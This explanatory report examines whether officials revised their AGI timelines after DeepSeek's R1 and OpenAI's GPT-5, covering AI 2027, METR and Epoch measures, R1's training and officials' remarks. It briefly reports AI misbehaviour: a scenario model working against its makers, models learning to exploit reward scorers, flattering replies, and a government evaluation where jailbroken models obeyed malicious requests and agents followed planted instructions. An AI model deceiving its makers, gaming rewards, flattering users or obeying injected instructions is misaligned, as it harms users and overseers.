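# How officials revised their expectations of AGI after DeepSeek and GPT-5

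## What counts as an AGI timeline, and as revising one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. Nobody knows when it will exist, and in 2025 people who advised American presidents on AI gave the public very different impressions of how near it was. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's top White House AI adviser until January 2025, gave the New York Times an interview that March, from which the journalist Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, took him to believe that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. In August, Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser in Donald Trump's White House, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" (quoted in the essay *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*).

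Three events that year were relevant to what officials said about AGI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, OpenAI's GPT-5 met a muted reception in August, and talk of an AI investment bubble spread in the autumn. The difference between Buchanan's and Krishnan's views doesn't show that such events changed official opinion, because the two come from different administrations and neither had contradicted himself. To find out whether any official changed an expectation, one has to know what the official expected beforehand and exactly what the expectation was about.

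### AGI and the dates people give for it

Speakers define AGI differently, so a date means little without the speaker's definition. The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the episode with Buchanan, describes a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task, which is a stricter test than matching them. Lee's phrase, "transformative AI", refers to the effect on the world and leaves open which skills the system has. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Since September 2026, President Trump has also used the word as a replacement name for AI in general, regardless of its capability.

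A timeline is a stated date, range or probability for the arrival of AGI or a similar milestone. "By 2030" and "a 30 percent chance by 2028" are timelines, but "AGI is coming" is not. "Imminent" is a borderline case because it could mean one year or five, and someone who rejects imminent AGI may still expect it in 2032. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* argues that critics rule out AGI within a narrow window and then make policy as if it were decades away.

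Readers can misunderstand even a numerical timeline if they mistake which number it is. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and spreads the remaining half over later decades. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2029. If a newspaper prints the mode one year and the median the next, it will report a delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

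In this report, an official is someone who holds public office or works for a government, legislature or central bank when they speak. Someone who has left, as Buchanan had by March 2025, is a former official. The distinction matters because former officials no longer have to defend the government's policy and no longer have access to its information.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, gives a very detailed timeline through the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, an AI that outdoes its best human researchers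 by August, and superintelligence by December. China steals one of the models. In October a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, and the story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

AI 2027 depicts a rapid take-off in the nine months from coder to superintelligence. A rapid take-off is the hypothesis that AI which improves itself would go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time. AI 2027 describes the speed-up as a multiplier on research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 by June 2027 and about 50 by September. Overall progress speeds up less, because AI 2027 estimates that about half of it comes from adding computing power,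 which grows at its ordinary rate. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast. Experiments also need chips, so hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each thinking at fifty times human speed, add far less than their number suggests. AI 2027 says the sequence could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

They did not expect all this in 2027 with any confidence. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast, that the story's pace had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admitted on the day, because the date would have been annoying to change. Alexander suggested there that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile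 fast case. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the organization behind the scenario, later set out the medians for AGI that two of the authors had held:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
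| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men did push their dates back, by between two and four years. Several newspapers made the change look different by comparing the old mode of 2027 with a new median, and some wrote as if the two men had once been sure of 2027. In August 2026 the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. It is fair to say from that result that the scenario was somewhat too fast, but not that it was disproven.

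### Four claims that travel together

When officials talk about AGI, they often conflate when it will arrive, how fast progress will be after that, who leads the race to build it, and whether investment in AI will earn a return. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Lifland's forecast from January 2026 separates the arrival of AGI from take-off. He expected full automation of coding about a year and a half later than his group's statistical model of AI progress did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model left out AI that improves hardware and AI that automates the wider economy, both of which would speed up the later stage. His coding forecast alone would have made him seem more skeptical than the model. An official could likewise drop the idea of an explosive take-off and still expect AGI by 2030.

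The lead is how far one competitor is ahead of another. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027. It steals a model in between, but OpenBrain still reaches its milestones. A government can therefore be alarmed by news that a rival has caught up without learning anything about when AGI will arrive. Expectations about the date can also change while policy on the race stays the same. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of how governments talk about AGI, argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to build it. If that critique is even roughly right, policy on the race held steady across two administrations whose advisers said opposite things about how close AGI was.

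A central banker who warns that AI shares are overpriced is making a claim about prices, and would have to say more to make one about AGI. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs in 2026, the year before it reaches superintelligence. Even after reaching superintelligence, its investors might do badly if competitors drove prices down. A company could also earn a good return on office software and never come near AGI.

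### Two measures of progress, and why neither gives a date

Two measures come up again and again in arguments about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then sets the model to work on the same tasks. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

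$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that sixteen near-copies count as four tasks. According to a METR note on the measure's limits (2026), by one of its main authors, the horizon is the amount of human labor the model can replace at even odds, and the model usually finishes much sooner. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI can work unattended. Much real work also requires better than even odds. In the original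 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizons for 80 percent reliability were roughly five times shorter.

A grader has to be able to check the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that much office work can't be checked this way, because the goal shifts, other people are involved, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR has tried to close some of the gap between its tasks and this kind of work. It published an update to its evaluations in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, and that models remain weaker at tasks needing judgment than at coding.

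The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, because a single benchmark can no longer tell models apart once they score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. When several models have taken the same tests, the overlap makes it possible to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale. A model earns a higher value by doing well on harder tests. Epoch chose the scale for convenience, so a value has no meaning alone, but a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope over time means faster progress. One weakness is that developers can make a model look more capable than it is by training it for particular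 benchmarks.

Neither measure shows what level would count as AGI. To get from a trend to a date, a forecaster has to assume how the trend will continue and how far up it AGI lies, and the date depends heavily on those assumptions. The original METR paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would reach tasks of one working month around 2030. *AI 2027* started from the same measurements, but noted that the doublings had become quicker since 2024 and assumed they would keep getting quicker. On that assumption, by March 2027 AI could reliably handle software tasks that take a person years. One argument for expecting the doublings to speed up is that AGI could presumably do a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The METR author says there is little data on how much they will speed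 up. He notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, that one parameter can move the first fully automated coder, a milestone short of AGI, anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### When a change of words is a change of mind

A revision needs two dated statements by the same speaker on the same claim. The speaker may be a person or an institution that publishes in its own name, such as a central bank.

Kokotajlo's forecast is a clear example of a revision. In January 2025 he gave 2027 as his median year for AGI. In February he gave 2028, called it a change, and attributed it mainly to an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmark results and real work. His explanation does not mention DeepSeek, which had released R1 only weeks before. Someone who had only the two dates might have credited DeepSeek with the shift.

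His earlier forecasts did not all predict the same event. The AI Futures Project plots them as one line going back to 2018, but in November 2020 he was predicting the date of a "point of no return", and in November 2023 the date of the automation of 99 percent of fully remote jobs. These events are related to AGI but not the same as it, and a strict reader would not count every step between them as a revision. If a professional forecaster who keeps records changes what he is predicting, politicians will do so far more.

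Commentators often rely on three kinds of evidence that fail the test. The first is silence. An official who spoke about AGI in spring and not in autumn may have changed his mind, or may have moved to a different portfolio. The second is a new office-holder with a new opinion. Comparing Buchanan with Krishnan shows only that the government changed. The third is a change of vocabulary, which is the hardest to discount because it sounds like a retreat, although disliking the term "AGI" is compatible with any timeline. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presenting AGI as imminent early in 2025 with Altman saying by August that the term was not useful.

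Readers can also miss a revision when the wording stays the same. Someone who says AGI is "two to three years" away in 2025 and repeats it in 2026 has made the expected date a year later, so a record of these statements needs their dates as well as their wording.

The test is strict, and it will miss officials who changed their minds in private. It also leaves few cases to count, because few officials ever gave a date. Most only described AGI as near, serious or overblown. When these officials later talk less about AGI and more about jobs, chips or exports, that usually counts as a change of emphasis rather than a revised timeline, because they gave no earlier date to compare.

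## January to March 2025: how officials read the DeepSeek release

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 was a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model in September 2024 with a preview of o1, which customers could use only through OpenAI's own services. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, under a license that let anyone download and adapt them. It also published its training method, which OpenAI had not done for o1.

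R1's scores came close to o1's. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 and with V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had released that same month:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (percent correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science (percent correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
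| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (percent solved) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (percent correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 performed about equally well in mathematics and programming, but R1 was somewhat weaker in science and much weaker at recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily access the model from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests slightly differently. On 24 January, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Users of the website vote by picking the better of two anonymous answers.

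### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books. Developers usually then trained such a model on solutions written by people. DeepSeek skipped that step at first and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

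The method depends on questions whose answers a computer can check. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. Training on one question went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 separate answers.
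2. The program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the required places.
3. The training software compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15.
4. It then adjusted the model so that better-than-average answers became more likely and worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model could move at once.

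The comparison in the third step is a simple formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, std is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the strength of the push towards or away from that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the reward for layout, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare right answer to a hard question therefore gets a strong push. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model has no difference in correctness to learn from. The method also saves computing power, because the main alternative needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going.

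DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning, without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Reinforcement learning was only partly responsible for these gains. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which allowed it to produce plausible attempts for training to select from.

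R1-Zero, the model from this first experiment, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and ran reinforcement learning again with a reward for keeping to one language. It then had the improved model write solutions in bulk and kept about 600,000 correct ones. DeepSeek added some 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. Simple programs can't check helpfulness or safety, so DeepSeek used other models to score them. It used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring models.

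DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. In this technique, called distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's written answers and gains much of its ability without the expensive trial and error. Distillation can also shorten a leader's advantage, because a rival could train on the answers of any model the leader sells access to.

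DeepSeek's researchers say that extending reinforcement learning to complex work that has no reliable checker remains an open challenge, which matters for AGI. Even in software engineering, where tests exist, they had done little reinforcement learning because the tests ran too slowly, and R1 improved only modestly on V3 at that work. R1 was therefore good evidence that AI would keep improving at tasks a computer can grade, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what people do at work.

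### The $6 million figure

R1 became famous for a training cost that was actually V3's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put that cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a reduced version of Nvidia's leading chip made for the Chinese market. The first stage of training, in which the model learned from text, accounted for $5.328 million and took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

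The figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said in the same passage that it excluded earlier research and experiments on design, algorithms and data. The figure is based on chip hours at an assumed rent, so it also doesn't include salaries or show what DeepSeek paid to buy its chips. In the last stage of V3's training, DeepSeek used answers from an early model of the R1 type. The budget for that stage is 5,000 chip hours, while R1-Zero alone later took 101,000, so the figure can hardly include the cost of making the early model.

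Training R1 cost a further $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero, according to a revised version of its paper that assumes the same rental price. R1 and its base model together therefore cost about $5.9 million to train. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, attributed the "less than $6 million" cost to R1 alone, as much of the press did, but he also pointed out that it excluded the research behind the model.

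V3 was still cheap to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse. Much of the saving came from a design that divides the model into specialized parts and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token.

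Some observers wondered whether DeepSeek had broken the scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the computing time DeepSeek reported for V3 against the older formulas. For a model of V3's size and design, they predict about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. This makes DeepSeek's figure believable, but it does not explain why V3 performed so well, because these formulas do not predict quality.

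Investors reacted a month after DeepSeek published the cost of training its model. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Nolan, in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, put Nvidia's loss at $600 billion, the worst single-day rout on record, and the loss across American shares at $1 trillion. Sellers reasoned that if a company could build a leading model with fewer and weaker chips, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's. The usual reply was the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it efficiently. Nvidia also pointed out that running a reasoning model takes many chips, whatever it cost to train.

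### What R1 implied for the date of AGI

R1 gave some reason to expect AGI sooner. When training becomes cheaper, the same budget buys a more capable model, and American companies were free to copy what DeepSeek had published. The later disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train strengthens this argument. If so little spending on reinforcement learning could double V3's score in competition mathematics, companies with billions of dollars had a lot of room to do more. Competition could also speed up progress. According to Nolan, Altman responded to R1 by promising to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases.

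But R1 had only matched a type of model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December. When a second company reaches a level that another has passed, forecasters learn little about when anyone will reach a much higher one. People who had followed o1 also already knew that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. In January they learned that the method was simpler and cheaper than it might have been.

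The release could even be read as a reason to expect a delay. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in Meyer's article that investors seemed to think a "fast follower" could capture much of the gain. If so, paying ten times as much to be first would make little sense, and companies that depended on investors might slow down. Trager added that nobody really knew whether the investors were right.

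The implications for the race with China were much clearer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that three to five American companies could already make models at or near the frontier, and that now a Chinese company could too. He thought that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he favored export controls on chips and ran a competitor of DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's scores support his claim that a Chinese company was at or near the frontier. A reasonable observer in January 2025 would have cut their estimate of America's lead substantially and brought their date for AGI forward slightly, if at all.

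R1 could also spread more widely because anyone could download it. American companies could in principle withdraw their models or refuse customers, but DeepSeek could not take R1 back from people who had copied it. Those people could also train it further for purposes that DeepSeek had tried to prevent. This matters for policy regardless of when AGI arrives, because it affects who will have the technology and how much governments can control them.

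### What officials said

On 27 January, Trump told a meeting of House Republicans that DeepSeek's rise was "a wake-up call for our industries", which he wanted to be "laser-focused on competing to win", Meyer reported. In remarks that Nolan quoted, he also called cheaper AI "a positive" and said he hoped American companies would find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions". These comments are about competition and cost, so they are not evidence of whether or when he expected AGI.

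By the next day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had commented that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". He wrote that he was confident in the United States "but we can't be complacent". He also took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules, which Sacks believed had held American companies back while Chinese companies faced no such restrictions. Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its AI companies.

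Sacks later estimated America's lead over China at three to six months. If he had given a larger figure before R1, this might be evidence that he had come to think America was less far ahead, though it isn't a timeline for AGI.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that surprised Americans in 1957 by showing how good Soviet rockets were. The comparison is to a rival's unexpected success, and it doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive.

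John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China, treated DeepSeek mainly as a threat to national security. In April, he and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, objected that DeepSeek passed on Americans' data, spread propaganda and used material it had obtained unlawfully (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). All three complaints could be valid even if DeepSeek's models were mediocre and AGI was far off. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, had predicted in January that national-security officials would be less pleased with DeepSeek than Trump was.

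None of these remarks gives a date for AGI, so none counts as a revised timeline. The dispute was about the size of the US lead. The House committee's report, published in April, opened with an unnamed American AI executive who dismissed claims of an 18-month lead and put it "closer to three months". The executive was correcting others in the industry, and the committee gave no earlier estimate of its own, so even for the lead it is easier to show that the discussion changed than that a particular official revised an estimate.

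### Ben Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein

Ben Buchanan was the one prominent government figure who discussed a date for AGI that spring, but his White House job had ended with the Biden administration, on the day DeepSeek released R1. His interview with the columnist Ezra Klein came out on 4 March, and the New York Times titled it *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. The present tense is misleading, because Buchanan could describe what the Biden administration had believed but could not speak for Trump's.

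Buchanan was also more cautious than the episode's title. The episode's description has AGI arriving "in just a couple of years", and Klein referred to a "two- to three-year time frame" in the conversation. Buchanan told Klein he wasn't sure that a system able to do almost any human cognitive task would exist within about four years, though he expected something like it. Lee's summary, that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, is closer to Buchanan's answer than Klein's range is.

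Buchanan based his expectation on trends. He argued that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming fairly soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. Such extrapolation can fail because the trends may not continue, or may continue without reaching AGI. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, attacked the interview's timeline. He agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but thought that Klein had declared it imminent with too much certainty and was probably wrong.

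DeepSeek did not change Buchanan's view. He told Klein that the company had capable people and improving algorithms but was still short of computing power, and that nothing about its model showed the scaling laws had failed. He took R1 as a reason to keep restricting China's access to chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said that the company's problem was the chip bans and never money. The paper nevertheless concludes that even effective chip controls cannot stop progress through better algorithms.

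Buchanan's expectation also appears to predate R1, so he seems not to have revised his timeline because of DeepSeek. In the interview he said that his colleagues had been laying the groundwork for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office" but that their successors would have to handle. He was speaking from memory and gave no year, but his account places the belief before January 2025. A later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, similarly traces the export controls to a small White House team that took scaling laws and computing power seriously before most other people did.

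Klein asked why the administration had made almost everything voluntary if the most transformative technology in history was a few years away. Buchanan replied that a government needs to understand what it is doing before it acts. He made an exception for chip controls, which he considered "a robustly good thing" because they gained time, and he defended the AI Safety Institute as a way to help the next administration cope. The administration's restraint makes it hard to judge how firmly Biden's advisers held their forecast. They may have doubted it more than the interview's title implies, or they may have been sure that AGI was coming but unsure what to do about it, which is roughly what Buchanan said.

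### Later assessments by Congress and the Commerce Department

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2025, summarizes four findings with varying confidence. It states without qualification that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through equipment connected to a company the US government lists as linked to China's military, and that DeepSeek covertly alters answers to suit the Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. It calls it "highly likely" that DeepSeek unlawfully distilled leading American models. It is most tentative about hardware, saying that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that American rules keep from China.

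The last two findings affect how to interpret R1's low cost. Tens of thousands of chips would be far more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train V3. Both numbers can be right, since one covers a single training run and the other everything the company uses, but a company with that many chips is a less striking example of succeeding with few. If DeepSeek also learned from American models, its success depended partly on the spending of the companies that built them, and a rival that relies on the leaders' models may be able to follow closely but not overtake them.

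DeepSeek's account of the distillation differs from the committee's. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It denies that DeepSeek deliberately added such text in the final phase of that training. The denial is narrower than the accusation because it doesn't cover everything DeepSeek did with its models afterwards, though the paper doesn't confirm the accusation either.

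The committee recommended stronger export controls and more action on the risks of Chinese models. Its second recommendation was that the government "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI". According to BusinessNow, a Maltese news site, this would have the Commerce Department and other agencies monitor China's progress towards AGI, including its researchers, data centers, energy projects and chip smugglers. This comes closer to a view on AGI than anything Trump, Sacks or Schumer said about DeepSeek. The committee evidently thought AGI plausible enough to watch for. But the recommendation gives no date, and a government might monitor a rival's progress whether AGI was five years away or twenty.

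The Commerce Department tested the models themselves. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Buchanan's AI Safety Institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and released the results on 30 September 2025. The American models included GPT-5, whose reception in August had been as muted as R1's was loud. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings:

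- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20 percent more.
- One American model performed at a similar level to V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average to use.
- With a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
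- Software agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

The finding on cost is the most surprising after January, when investors panicked over what DeepSeek had spent on training. CAISI instead measured what a customer pays to get a given level of performance, and on that measure at least one American model was cheaper. The rise in downloads, however, confirms that R1 helped Chinese models spread.

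Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, claimed more than his department's tests showed when he announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The tests showed a clear American lead at one point in time, but a difference in the number of tasks solved doesn't translate into months, so V3.1 could have been a long way behind or only one release behind. NIST presented the evaluation as a response to Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

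The executive's "three months" in April and Lutnick's "far behind" in September don't show that Washington changed its mind about the lead, since they came from different people with different evidence. The statements also had little effect on the policy each accompanied. The House Select Committee on China had used a narrow lead to argue for tighter export controls. In another report, it attributes China's "lagging model capabilities" to weaker chips, and complains that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept America from making full use of its advantage in chips.

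## August 2025: what GPT-5 was and what it showed about progress

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. The name covered several models. In ChatGPT, a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered harder ones, according to The Decoder. A separate program, the router, chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI kept training the router on users' behavior, including when they switched models manually. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller "mini" version of each model, and the most expensive personal subscription added GPT-5 pro, which reasoned for even longer than gpt-5-thinking.

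According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's everyday model, and gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, a reasoning model. How much of an improvement GPT-5 was therefore depended on which model someone had used before. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that even among paying customers, only a small percentage had used a reasoning model on any given day. GPT-5's router gave all of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users some access to one, and CSET expected this to feel like a massive improvement to most of them. People who already used o3 every day, as many reviewers of AI models presumably did, had much less to gain.

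### Why the launch disappointed people

OpenAI had raised expectations for GPT-5. The day before its release, Altman told journalists that it felt like talking to a "PhD level expert in any topic" (Goldman 2025, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*). He also called it a "significant step" towards AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

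Much of what went wrong with GPT-5 had little to do with the models' abilities. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed immediately. A faulty router can send a hard question to the fast model, and users could not easily tell which model had answered, so they would have blamed GPT-5 as a whole for bad answers. OpenAI also set tight usage limits and removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice.

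Many users missed GPT-4o because they found GPT-5 cold. One wrote on Reddit that they had "literally lost" their "only friend overnight". Some of the coldness may have been deliberate, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. In the company's own tests, flattering replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent, and it had acknowledged that such changes can make users less satisfied. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," Altman told reporters at a dinner the following week (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He added that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them, a claim nobody outside the company could check.

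The name GPT-5 caused a different sort of disappointment. People remembered the jump from GPT-3, which could barely follow instructions, to GPT-4, which companies built into their products. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each new number, then used the name GPT-5 for a refinement. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* recounts that New Scientist took GPT-5's "modest gains" as a sign that progress was slowing, and that the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". White House advisers were soon also dismissing the idea that AGI was imminent.

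Obsolete objects to these verdicts because reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had looked remarkable next to models built years earlier. By the time GPT-5 came out, companies were releasing models far more often, and the same total progress spread over more releases makes each one look minor. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but that after February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times and a model typically held it for seven weeks.

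Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already arrived with OpenAI's reasoning models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 scored 125.8, o3 scored 147.1 and GPT-5 scored 150, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. About 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had therefore been gained by the time OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Transformer and Obsolete both suggest that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5". The release with that name would then have brought a bigger improvement and probably better headlines.

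Scores on some familiar tests were also too high to rise much further. New Scientist's reporter told Obsolete that he had relied on two of these tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, so no later model could gain another 42 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67 percent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent. Scores on SWE-bench Verified could still rise substantially. Obsolete gives 2.8 percent for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 65 percent for GPT-5, while OpenAI reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5 using its own set-up and 477 of the test's problems.

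### Was GPT-5 a test of scaling?

Gary Marcus had long argued that scaling, or training language models with ever more data and computing power, would not produce AGI, and GPT-5 looked like a decisive example. In the Financial Times, he called it a "central icon of the entire scaling approach" and said the approach had not worked. His argument is reasonable if GPT-5 was the product of much more scaling. OpenAI had spent more than two years getting to GPT-5, and on launch day Altman still told journalists that scaling laws "absolutely" held.

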